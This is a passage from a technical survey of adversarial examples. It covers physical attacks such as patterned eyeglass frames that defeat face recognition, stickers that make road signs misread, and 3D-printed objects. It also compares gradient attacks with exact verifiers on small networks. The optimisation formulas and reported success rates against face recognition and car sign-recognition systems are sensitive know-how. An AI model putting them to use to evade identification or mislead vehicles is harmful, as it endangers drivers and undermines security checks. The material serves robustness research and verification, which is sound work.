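They then replaced the camera with artificial distortions, applied one at a time to 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative attacks, though no distortion destroyed every example. The difference fits the co-adaptation account, since a brightness change shifts all the pixels together and largely preserves the differences between neighbours, while blur and compression don't.

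Kurakin and colleagues took the photographs in normal indoor light, with the camera pointing roughly straight at the page. They didn't adapt the attacks to the camera, so they regard their success rates as a lower bound on what a more specialised attack could achieve.

They did not run an exact attack either, and Inception v3 is far too large for one to finish. An exact search for the minimum distortion would probably have done badly on printed photographs, because the nearest adversarial example lies at the very edge of the wrong class. If the boundary there is nearly flat, random disturbance from a camera would push the example back across it about half the time. The basic Carlini–Wagner attack has the same weakness. An exact attack that looked for the most confident mistake within ε would have more of a margin, but it would still optimize the digital file without accounting for printing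 and photographing.

### Eyeglass frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, attacked face-recognition networks and planned for the printer and camera from the start. They first tested the attack digitally, letting gradient descent change all of a face's pixels. It fooled the network every time, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the size of the attack. Printed ballots read by a scanner pose the same difficulty.

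Their solution was to make large changes in a small area. They printed patterns on paper, cut them out and stuck them to the front of a pair of thick-rimmed glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the image. To find a pattern r that makes the wearer look like a target person t, they solved

minimise Σ L(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where the sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer. Summing over many photographs rules out patterns that work only for one expression or pose. The attack also shifted and rotated the frames slightly at every step of gradient descent, because glasses don't sit in exactly the same place each time.

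TV stands for total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

It is large for patterns that raise one pixel and lower the next, as in the two-input example, and a camera records such patterns poorly. For each pixel, the non-printability score (NPS) multiplies together the distances from that pixel's colour to each of 30 colours the printer can produce, so it is zero if the colour matches one of them exactly. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much fooling power the attacker gives up for smoothness and printability.

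Three of the researchers wore the glasses to attack two networks trained to recognise their faces. One network recognised ten people and the other 143. Simulated glasses had fooled both networks in every attempt. With real glasses, the wearers avoided being recognised as themselves in 80% to 100% of photographs, although one of them needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, against the ten-person network. Sharif and colleagues suspect that this network had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person from the lab among its subjects who wore them.

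Passing for a randomly chosen person was harder. A 41-year-old man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photographs, and four of the six pairings succeeded at least that often, but the other two succeeded only about 16% of the time. The simulated results did not predict this gap. The conditions were also fairly favorable to the attack, since the subjects stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without exterior windows, and kept a neutral expression.

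### Stickers on road signs

A road sign has to be readable from many distances and angles, which makes it a harder object to attack than a face in front of a fixed camera. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed an attack called RP2 for this case. It looks for a sticker pattern δ that solves

minimise λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), y*)]

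where y* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and E is the average over many views xᵢ of the sign. The mask M is 1 where stickers may go and 0 elsewhere, so the attack can't use the background, which changes as the car moves. Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in each view. Some of the views were real photographs taken at different distances and angles, and others came from cropping, darkening or distorting such photographs by computer. NPS is the same printability score that Sharif and colleagues used.

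Eykholt and colleagues found that the position of the stickers mattered. They first ran the attack over the whole sign with an L1 penalty on the change. This penalty favours large changes to a few pixels, so the result indicated where the network was most vulnerable. They then placed the stickers there and reran the attack with an L2 penalty.

They tested the result on two classifiers they had built themselves, one for 17 common American signs and one trained mainly on German signs. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the American classifier label it "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet away. The margin was sometimes narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. A version of the stickers that looked like graffiti worked from only 10 of the 15 positions. The first version worked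 in 80% of the stationary tests on the German-trained classifier.

The drive-by test used a phone mounted on a car that approached the sign at up to 20 miles per hour. Eykholt and colleagues classified every tenth frame of the video, and the stickers produced the intended label in 84.8% of these frames on the American classifier and 87.5% on the German-trained one. They had cropped each image by hand so that the sign always filled it the same way. With random crops that contained most of the sign, the intended label appeared in 70% of images on the American classifier and 60% on the German-trained one, though both classifiers gave a wrong label in at least 90%. A car has to detect a sign before classifying it, so the figures with random crops are probably closer to how the attack would perform on the road.

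The attack also worked on Inception v3, the network that Kurakin and colleagues had used. A single sticker made the network label a microwave oven as a phone in nine of ten photographs.

### Averaging over every view

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this idea, which they call expectation over transformation. The attacker first writes down a distribution T of everything that might happen to the object between its manufacture and the classifier, including rotation, distance, lighting and camera noise. The attack then looks for the x′ that solves

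maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

where t is a random draw from T and E is the average over such draws. The first term is the classifier's log-probability for the wrong label y*. The second holds the altered object close to the original, as a camera would see both of them, using a colour scale called LAB on which equal distances look roughly equal to people. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so at each gradient step the attack estimates it from a fresh sample of transformations.

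In the two-input example, suppose the attack has to work both with and without the blur. Lowering one input and raising the other no longer helps, since the blur cancels the two changes. The attacker has to lower both inputs, and the smallest limit that allows success rises from 0.5 to 1. Athalye and colleagues observed that attacks on real images also generally needed larger changes when they had to work across a wider range of transformations.

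For a 3D object, x is the coloured texture that covers the surface, and t renders the object from a random viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, every pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. Rendering can therefore be written as Mx + b, for some matrix M and vector b, which makes it possible to compute the gradient with respect to the texture. Each step averaged over 40 views, and up to 80% of them could be reused from the previous step because new views are slow to compute.

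Athalye and colleagues also attacked Inception v3, choosing the target labels at random. In simulation, 200 textures for ten objects produced the intended label from 83.4% of random viewpoints on average. They then had two of the objects 3D-printed in colour and photographed each 100 times from all around.

| Object and intended label | Intended label | Another wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
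| Turtle, as a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong labels were close to the intended one, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

The distribution was only a rough model of the real conditions. It let the brightness vary from half to double. It also let each colour channel be off by up to 30%, because the printer's colours differed from one print to the next. The attack is not guaranteed to work in conditions outside the distribution. Athalye and colleagues did not print any objects with an ordinary single-view attack for comparison, so it is hard to say how much the averaging contributed to the physical results.

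### Putting the printer inside the attack

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, did make that kind of comparison. The changes in the earlier physical attacks were often easy to see, partly because the attacker had to allow for a whole range of possible distortions. Xu and colleagues used the actual distortion. At each step of PGD they printed the current image, photographed it, and computed the loss on the photograph. A printer and a camera have no gradient to compute, so they pretended that the photograph was the file plus a constant:

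f(d(x + δ)) = f(x + δ + C)

Here d is the process of printing and photographing the image, and C is the measured difference between the photo and the file. The attack therefore uses the photo's true loss, and it computes the gradient at the photo but applies it to the file.

This works if brightening a pixel in the file brightens the same pixel in the photo. Xu and colleagues argue that the sign of the gradient is then always right, and PGD uses only the sign. They acknowledge that badly aligned photos break the assumption, and the sign can also be wrong if the camera blurs neighbouring pixels together. A 12-step attack needed 13 printouts, including one for its random start, and the whole experiment used 113 sheets of paper.

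They repeated Kurakin and colleagues' setup with a different network, ResNet-50, and six images, five of which the network recognised when clean. Ordinary PGD fooled the network on all six files at every perturbation limit (ε) tested. In photographs of the printed images, the network still recognised three of the six at ε = 2, 4 and 8, and two at ε = 16. When the attack included the printer, the network recognised two at ε = 2 and none at the three larger limits. These images worked poorly as digital attacks, however, and at ε = 4 the network recognised three of the six files but none of the photographs. Six images are too few for a reliable success rate, but the same attack with and without the printer gave clearly different results at three limits.

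Xu and colleagues also ran a larger comparison in a driving simulator, where they attacked a detector of vehicles and pedestrians in 20 street scenes that each contained a poster-like patch. With an ordinary painting on the patch, the detector's average precision, a score that accounts for missed objects and false alarms, was 43.29%. An attack that could change the patch without limit, but ignored how the simulator would render it, lowered the score only to 38.73%. An attack that used the rendered scene lowered it to 33.20% while changing each colour value by at most 2 out of 255, and to 4.22% with a limit of 8.

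### Knowledge of the camera or knowledge of the classifier

These attacks all use detailed knowledge of printers, cameras and the shapes of objects, and they beat attacks that lack it. They take only a gradient from the classifier. Changing the printer would require more work than changing the network. Sharif and colleagues, for example, printed and photographed a palette to find out which colours their printer could produce. These attacks belong with the adapted gradient attacks, but the attacker adapts to the camera and the scene instead of to a defence.

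They therefore can't settle whether an attack that exploits the network's structure would beat PGD. They do show that which of two attacks is stronger depends on the attacker's goal. More optimisation made Kurakin and colleagues' attacks stronger when the network was given image files, but weaker when it was given photographs. Other researchers later overcame this by including the camera's effects in the function being optimised.

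In principle, an exact attack could use the same knowledge. Since each view of a 3D object is a weighted sum of texture pixels, a mixed-integer linear program could contain one copy of a ReLU network for every view, with all the copies sharing a single texture. The solver would search for the texture that fools the most copies. With 40 views, even Tjeng and colleagues' 500-unit MNIST network, which often takes too long to verify on its own, would become a problem with 20,000 ReLUs. The answer would be exact only for those 40 views, and a car's camera or a face scanner would capture other views.

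### Tests on commercial cars

The road-sign experiments attacked classifiers that researchers had built. A production car's software is secret, so an attacker has to build the attack on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the car. The first success came in 2019, when *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving.

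In a broader test of commercial systems, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that published attacks could work reliably against certain functions, but that this success did not generalise, so attacks succeeded much less often overall than expected.

Part of the reason seems to be that commercial systems store a sign once they recognise it and keep it until the car has driven past, so an attack meant to hide a stop sign has to work continuously from the moment the sign becomes readable. Fooling 84.8% of frames, as Eykholt and colleagues did, may then not be enough. If the frames were independent and the classifier read the rest correctly, the chance of fooling ten in a row would be about 19%. Imperfect transfer is the other likely reason. The test on cars can't fully separate the two, because nobody outside the manufacturers can run a white-box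 attack on the same systems.

Research classifiers without such a memory are still fairly easy to fool, even with attacks transferred from other networks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which two printed RP2 bars covered about 19% of a real Speed Limit 35 sign. Four undefended networks classified photographs of the sign taken at four distances, from 76 to 458 cm, and got six of the 16 cases right. With the paper's proposed defence, they got 12 right. The attacker had made the bars for other networks, and a gradient attack aimed directly at the defended ones might have done better.

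Making a car see a fake sign is easier than hiding a real one from it, because a car that remembers the signs it detects may need to misread the fake only briefly. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design patterns that look to people like logos or graffiti but that a car reads as a traffic sign. They optimised the patterns with full access to a surrogate model, then tested them on the recognition systems of two leading car brands, where they succeeded 97% of the time. The patterns aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, which are made by applying a limited change to an image that the model labels correctly. According to Ma and colleagues, earlier fake-sign attacks transferred poorly because adjusting individual pixels fitted the patterns too closely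 to the surrogate. Their own patterns come from a generator trained on ordinary pictures, and in their tests this helped more than finer control over the pixels did.

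## Small networks whose nearest adversarial example is known

For a network of a few dozen units that classifies handwritten digits, a solver can often find the adversarial example closest to a given image. Researchers can then measure how much farther from the image a gradient attack's example lies. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a commercial car's sign-recognition system because the system is too large and access to it is too restricted.

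### Ninety searches on a small digit reader

In 2017 Carlini and colleagues made this measurement on a network that had 24 ReLUs in each hidden layer and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They also trained a second copy on adversarial examples generated by PGD, following Mądry and colleagues. For each network, they tried to get each of ten test images misclassified as each of the nine other digits, a total of 90 searches. Each search began with the Carlini–Wagner attack and then used the Reluplex binary search from the first section.

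At each step of the binary search, Reluplex checks whether any adversarial example lies within a given distance. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method much like the relaxing and splitting in the theoretical section. If the relaxed linear problem has no solution, there is no adversarial example within that distance. If it has a solution that the real network wouldn't produce, Reluplex either adjusts the values and tries again or splits the problem on one ReLU.

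The one-ReLU function from the theoretical section, f(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 2.5 · ReLU(x − 0.3), shows both outcomes. Suppose an attack starting at x = 0 has found an adversarial example at x = 1. The binary search first tries a distance of 0.5, within which the ReLU's output ranges from 0 to 0.2. Even if the solver chooses x and the ReLU's output independently, f can't fall below 0.25, so there is no adversarial example within that distance.

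At a distance of 0.75, the looser problem has a solution with x = −0.75 and a ReLU output of 0.45. The real ReLU would output 0 there, so Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit off and one with it on. f is at least 0.625 in the first case and at least 0.25 in the second, so neither contains an adversarial example. The minimum distortion is therefore between 0.75 and 1, and the search continues toward the true value, 0.875.

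The results under L∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Network | Searches | Mean distance, Carlini–Wagner attack | Mean distance, nearest example found | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 that finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary training | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 81 that finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training | all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |

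The last column averages the gaps of the individual searches, so it differs slightly from the gap between the two means. The attack overshot by about 0.004, or one step on a 255-step grey scale, on the ordinary network and by four or five steps on the adversarially trained one.

Carlini and colleagues also used these searches to test adversarial training. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The gradient attack alone would have given almost the same estimate of how much the defence helped, but without proof that no closer examples existed.

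In seven of the 35 searches, however, adversarial training had brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average. Carlini and colleagues took this as a reason to test a defence on many inputs, but left open how to choose them. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn used a verifier to study how the distance to the nearest adversarial example is distributed over a set of inputs. They found that adversarial training significantly improved this distribution in most cases, on both training and test data.

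### Why descent started in the wrong direction

In many individual searches, the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the best one the gradient attack found. These large gaps tended to occur on the same images. For a handwritten 9 on the adversarially trained network, the nearest examples were 21% to 47% closer than the attack's, depending on the target digit.

Carlini and colleagues looked at the most extreme cases and found that, for most target digits, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest example and then settled in a local minimum farther from the original image. The same thing happens to the gradient attack on the one-ReLU function, where the slope at the starting point leads to the wrong end of the interval.

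They then moved the image a small step toward the nearest adversarial example, which they knew from Reluplex, and restarted gradient descent from there. This time it converged to that example, but an attacker without Reluplex doesn't know which direction to start in.

Random steps before the descent did not help significantly, probably in large part because an MNIST image has 784 pixels. In a space with that many dimensions, a random step typically moves only about 1/28 of its length (1/√784) along any particular direction. Almost all of the step is at right angles to the direction of the nearest adversarial example, so it brings the image hardly any closer.

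An attacker who will accept any wrong digit has an easier task, because only the closest of the nine targets matters. The average gap for that attacker may be smaller than 12%. But the gaps on one image tend to be large or small together, so taking the best of nine targets wouldn't always help.

### The searches that ran out of time

On the ordinary network, the average Carlini–Wagner distance was 0.042 for the 38 searches that finished and 0.063 for all 90, so it must have been about 0.078 for the 52 that did not finish. The finished searches were therefore mostly those with a close adversarial example, and they may not be typical.

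The 6.0% figure for all 90 doesn't solve this problem, because it is only a lower bound on the average gap. For the 52 unfinished searches, it uses the nearest example found so far, which was often little better than the one the attack had supplied. The table implies an average improvement of about 2% on these searches. We can't tell whether the attack was nearly optimal on them or Reluplex had too little time.

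The results for the adversarially trained network are easier to trust because 81 of its 90 searches finished. Carlini and colleagues couldn't explain why this network was easier to analyse. They suspected that its ReLUs switched less often, so they counted how many changed state between each image and its adversarial example. The counts did not differ significantly between the two networks.

Carlini and colleagues also tried L1, where measuring the distance adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. On the ordinary network, only six searches finished, with an average gap of 35%, which they disregarded because there were so few. On the adversarially trained network, 64 finished, with an average gap of 6.3%.

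### Tightening the bounds

Tjeng and colleagues examined all 10,000 MNIST test images instead of ten. Their mixed-integer linear program found minimum distortions two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. On the networks it handled best, deciding whether each test image had an adversarial example within ε took about ten hours in total on eight processors.

Much of the speed comes from calculating, before the main search, the range of inputs that each ReLU could receive within ε. A unit that can't switch within its range needs no yes-or-no variable, as in the one-ReLU example with a small ε.

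The fastest way to calculate these ranges is interval arithmetic, which works layer by layer and treats the units in a layer as if they varied independently. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, one unit outputs x + 1, another outputs x, and a unit in the next layer receives the first output minus the second, minus 0.5. The x cancels, so this unit always receives 0.5. Interval arithmetic puts the first output between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, which gives a range of −0.5 to 1.5, so it cannot rule out that the unit switches. Linear programming is slower, but it gives exactly 0.5 because it takes into account that both outputs depend on the same x.

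Tjeng and colleagues therefore use interval arithmetic first, then linear programming only for the units it leaves undecided. On one MNIST network this took 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 seconds when they used linear programming throughout. The solver also drops any rival digit whose highest possible score is below another digit's lowest, since that rival can never win.

The following averages are for MNIST networks at ε = 0.1.

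| Network | ReLUs | ReLUs that might switch | Rival digits left | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 2.4 | 3.5 s |
| Same architecture, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 5.9 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 2.1 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, another certified method | 500 | 298 | 9.0 | 312 s |

Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss within ε. In the convolutional networks, it left few units that could switch. For more than 95% of images on the first network, the solver found the answer without splitting. The 500-unit network was the smallest of the four, but the solver took longest on it and often exceeded the time limit.

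Whether researchers can find a network's true adversarial error thus depends heavily on its training. Even fairly crude changes can help. When Tjeng and colleagues set most of the 500-unit network's smallest weights to zero, its ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the possible range for its adversarial error narrowed from 14.36–30.81% to 15.03–18.26%. This makes the upper end of the original network's range look unlikely, but it doesn't settle that network's true error, because the pruned network is a different one.

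### How many images PGD missed

The next table compares the adversarial error found by PGD with the true value. The four MNIST rows are for separate networks with the same small convolutional architecture, each trained to resist the ε in its row. For CIFAR-10, the solver ran out of time on a few images, so the true value is known only to within a narrow range. The last column gives the share of breakable images on which PGD failed. An image is breakable if the network labels it correctly but it has an adversarial example within ε.

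| Images and ε | Test error without attack | Error found by PGD | True adversarial error | Breakable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

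At ε = 0.1, PGD missed 27 of the 10,000 test images, and at 0.4 it missed 976. On all of the networks, the solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded.

The largest gap comes from a network that few people would want to use, because it misclassifies a quarter of the digits before any attack. The second CIFAR-10 network is even less accurate, mislabeling nearly three-quarters of the photographs. But it is a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, so gaps of this kind aren't confined to tiny models.

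One comparison suggests that PGD does not do unusually badly on networks produced by certified training, at least for small perturbation limits. A fully connected network with 400 ReLUs, trained on PGD examples instead, had a true adversarial error of 9.74% at ε = 0.1, and PGD found 9.03%. PGD missed about 12% of this network's breakable images, close to the 11% in the first row.

### Misses near the limit

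Tjeng and colleagues grouped the breakable MNIST images by their true minimum distortion and ran PGD once on each image, from a random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached ε.

PGD succeeds if the gradient leads from its starting point to an adversarial example. When the nearest adversarial example is much closer than ε, a large part of the permitted region is likely to be adversarial, and many starting points lead there. If ε is 0.4 and the nearest example is at 0.39, every adversarial example must change at least one pixel by 0.39 or more. The adversarial examples may then occupy only a small part of the region, near its edge, that fewer starting points lead to.

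Distance is only part of the explanation. When two networks had adversarial examples at the same distance, well inside both limits, PGD did better on the one trained to resist smaller changes. Tjeng and colleagues also warn that someone could exploit the pattern to make a network that isn't robust look robust to PGD, by training it so that as many of its nearest adversarial examples as possible lie just inside ε.

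This pattern helps reconcile the two experiments, one with an average gap of 12% and the other with up to 43% of breakable images missed. If the limit ε were 0.4, an attack that always overshot the minimum distortion by 12% would miss every image whose nearest adversarial example was between 0.357 and 0.4 away. When many images lie in that band, a small error in distance can produce a large error in the share of images broken, particularly when ε is the value that the network was trained to resist.

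### An 8 that PGD could not break

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of a single miss. They trained networks with interval arithmetic, the same fast method that Tjeng and colleagues use for their first pass. At each training step, this method computes the worst class scores that any change within ε could produce, and the network learns to classify correctly even with those scores.

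The example is a handwritten 8, image 1,365 of the MNIST test set. At ε = 0.1, PGD ran for 200 steps from each of ten starting points, and the network still classified PGD's best attempt as an 8. A mixed-integer solver found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a 2.

Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss on the plane through the original image, PGD's best attempt and the solver's example, and saw two likely reasons for the failure. First, the adversarial examples occupied only a corner of the permitted region. PGD takes steps of a set size and is pulled back whenever it leaves the region, so unless the steps become small enough, it can bounce between the edges without landing in the corner. Second, over much of the region, the gradient pointed toward PGD's solution and away from the solver's, which smaller steps would not fix.

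One illustrative image can't show how common such failures are, but Gowal and colleagues also ran the same 200-step, ten-start PGD on whole test sets and compared the results with a verifier's. They counted every image the verifier left undecided as breakable, so their figures give only an upper limit on the share that PGD missed. The table lists those limits alongside the exact shares from Tjeng and colleagues' small convolutional networks.

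| ε on MNIST | Tjeng and colleagues, certified training | Gowal and colleagues, similar certified training | Gowal and colleagues, interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | at most 6% | at most 10% |
| 0.2 | 18% | at most 8% | at most 21% |
| 0.3 | 21% | at most 6% | at most 30% |
| 0.4 | 43% | not reported | at most 34% |

The first two columns of results come from different networks, but the two networks at ε = 0.3 are otherwise similar. Their ordinary test errors are 11.40% and 13.52%, and their adversarial errors are 25.79% and at most 26.92%. PGD missed about 20% of the breakable images on the first network and at most 6% on the second. The most likely reason for the difference is that Gowal and colleagues ran a stronger version of PGD. If so, much of the gap that Tjeng and colleagues measured came from how they ran the attack.

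The results for networks with interval training are less reassuring. On one that misclassified only 1.66% of unaltered digits, the same strong PGD may have missed up to 30% of the breakable images at ε = 0.3. The true share may be much lower, because some of that 30% are images the verifier couldn't decide.

### Aircraft networks and other optimisers

Strong and colleagues compared attacks by how high a value each could reach. This measure separates an attack that barely fails from one that fails badly, which a yes-or-no comparison does not. They used two groups of aviation networks instead of digit classifiers, which have hundreds of inputs. Networks in the first group use a grey image of 16 × 8 pixels to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centre line, and the task was to make that estimate as large as possible within a box around the original image. The second group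 is the 45 collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex. Each has only five inputs and assigns a cost to each possible manoeuvre, and the task was to raise the cost of the expected manoeuvre as far as possible above that of another.

Exact solvers found the true maximum where they could. Strong and colleagues then ran three gradient methods on the same tasks: the fast gradient sign method, PGD, and L-BFGS, an older optimiser that uses successive gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. L-BFGS came closest to the true maximum. Many results were near it, but some fell well short, mostly where the true maximum was high.

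All three methods use only gradients, so when L-BFGS beats PGD, it can't be because L-BFGS uses more information about the network's structure. Carlini and Wagner had found something similar when they changed the loss function. A comparison between PGD and an exact solver therefore partly measures the weakness of PGD itself.

The gradient methods typically took well under a second. The exact solvers had two hours per task, and one finished all 180 runway tasks, averaging about 18 seconds each. The best solver finished only 97 of the 180 collision-avoidance tasks. The comparison with the gradient methods excludes tasks that no solver finished, so it has the same selection problem as Carlini and colleagues' 38 searches. Strong and colleagues conclude that the gradient methods may often be close enough if the user doesn't need a guarantee.

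They also searched for minimum distortions on four MNIST networks with up to 800 ReLUs. The exact solvers did worse here, and the best one finished 61 of 200 searches. On one of these networks, a change of 0.001 per pixel was enough to change one digit's label, while another digit needed a change of 0.048 to be classified as a particular wrong digit.

### When the exact solver falls behind

An exact attack that stops early can be weaker than PGD. Tjeng and colleagues ran the same verifier with different solvers on the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1. With Gurobi, a commercial solver, the verifier found the true adversarial error of 4.38%. With GLPK, a slower open-source solver, it ran out of time on almost 4% of the images and could show only that the error was between 3.50% and 7.30%. PGD found an error of 4.11%, which is higher than the 3.50% lower bound from the verifier with GLPK.

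GAMS's *Speed vs. Guarantees* (2025), a software vendor's blog post, describes the same problem on 30 small networks with one to five hidden layers. The task was to change the label of one MNIST image to the runner-up digit within ε = 0.1. One method was an exact mixed-integer search with a 4,000-second limit. The other wrote the ReLUs as equations without binary variables and used a local optimiser, which is fast but may settle in a local minimum.

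The exact search finished on 23 networks, and on all of them the two methods agreed about whether an adversarial example existed. The exact search ran out of time on the other seven. On three of these, the local optimiser found an adversarial example in less than two seconds, although the exact search had found none. On one other, the exact search found an example before time ran out and the local optimiser found none.

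GAMS then ran the local optimiser again on that network from different starting points. The second run found an adversarial example, and the fifth matched the exact search's best result. Restarts helped here, whereas random steps had done little for Carlini and colleagues. However, the two tests used different optimisers and measured different things, and a search for any example within ε can succeed without finding the nearest one. The local optimiser works with equations for every unit in the network, so in the four grades from the first section it is a heuristic structural search rather than a plain gradient attack.

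### Two readings of the same numbers

Carlini and colleagues took their average gap of about 12% as support for Mądry and colleagues' hypothesis that first-order attacks are close to universal. If gradient attacks nearly find the worst case, training a network on them should also protect it against other attacks. The exact results on the adversarially trained network gave no sign that it had only learned to resist one method. Carlini and colleagues still saw room for better attacks, because the gap was 30% or more in some individual searches.

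Gowal and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the 8 that PGD couldn't break, and they cite Tjeng and colleagues' results as further evidence. In their view, showing that a network is robust requires a proof for every permitted input, and surviving PGD is not a true measure of robustness.

The disagreement is partly about what the measurement is for. Carlini and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training moves the nearest adversarial examples farther away, and for that the gradient attack gave nearly the right answer. Someone who must rely on the network's answer for a particular image needs to know whether that image has an adversarial example. PGD found none for the 8 although one existed, and knowing that the average gap was 12% would not have helped.

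The hypothesis itself is harder to judge from these results, because it covers only first-order attacks and exact solvers aren't first-order. The solvers found better maxima on these networks, but another gradient attack might have missed them too. The L-BFGS results are closer to a direct test and suggest that PGD isn't always the best first-order method, at least for small aviation networks.

All the PGD runs compared here with exact results on image classifiers date from before 2020, when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack. A current gradient attack, with several loss functions and adaptive step sizes, would probably succeed on some of the 976 images where PGD failed at ε = 0.4. The true error of 48.98% does not depend on the attack, so the old networks are still useful for testing new attacks. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*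 (2020) used them this way, comparing PGD results with bounds from Tjeng and colleagues' verifier.

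## Inputs that gradient attacks cannot break and verifiers cannot certify

Exact attacks time out on many networks. If gradient attacks have also failed on an image, nobody knows whether it has an adversarial example within ε. Researchers have tried heuristic structural searches on such images because these can search inputs that following the gradient wouldn't reach, and still stop after a few minutes.

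### One linear region at a time

Each linear piece of a ReLU network covers a set of inputs, called a linear region, over which no unit switches on or off. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, built an attack that handles one region at a time. It picks a point y, runs the network on it and notes which units are on. Within y's region, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one is v·z + b for some vector v and number b. The nearest adversarial example to an image x in that region is x + δ, where δ solves

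minimise ‖δ‖ subject to v·(x + δ) + b ≥ 0, with x + δ inside the region.

The region's edges are linear inequalities, one for each unit, so under L2 this is a quadratic program with no false minima.

The attack is gradient-free only in a loose sense, because v is the gradient of the score difference at y. It adds information about how far that gradient remains valid. In the one-ReLU example from the theoretical section, the attack needs only one point to the right of 0.3, such as 0.31. The solver then directly finds the true minimum distortion, 0.875.

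Real networks have far too many regions to check them all. Even the neighbours of a single region are too many to list, because the solution usually lies in a corner where many edges meet. Croce and Hein therefore start from an adversarial example found by DeepFool, a fast gradient attack, and pick random points around the best example so far. The solver then searches the region containing each point.

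On two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden units, this region search found the true minimum distortion for all 50 test images, as Croce and Hein confirmed with an exact solver. The Carlini–Wagner attack found distortions that were 2.7% and 6.9% larger than the minimum on average, and about 45% larger at worst. The region search took about two seconds or less per image, while their version of the exact solver took more than 1,000 seconds.

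On 16 of 18 larger networks, with 1,024 to 10,240 hidden units, the region search improved on the Carlini–Wagner attack by 1.3% to 9.0% on average. But it could also get stuck. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, it did clearly worse than the gradient attack on 79 of 1,000 images, and in the worst case its example was more than twice as far from the original image. After seven runs in a row, it had beaten the gradient attack on only 24 of those 79 images.

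### An overestimated MNIST network

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended the attack to networks with up to 2.9 million units. Writing out the inequalities would take too much memory, so this version computes the products its solver needs with forward and backward passes through the network. The solver also keeps a lower bound on the distance to any adversarial example in the region, and abandons the region once that bound exceeds the smallest distance found so far. To find starting points, this version takes the nearest training images from other classes and moves each one toward x until it reaches the decision boundary, instead of using the output of another attack.

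The largest gap came from an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes. Croce and colleagues attacked it under L2 instead. The table gives the share of 500 test images that the network still classified correctly.

| L2 limit | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 steps | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
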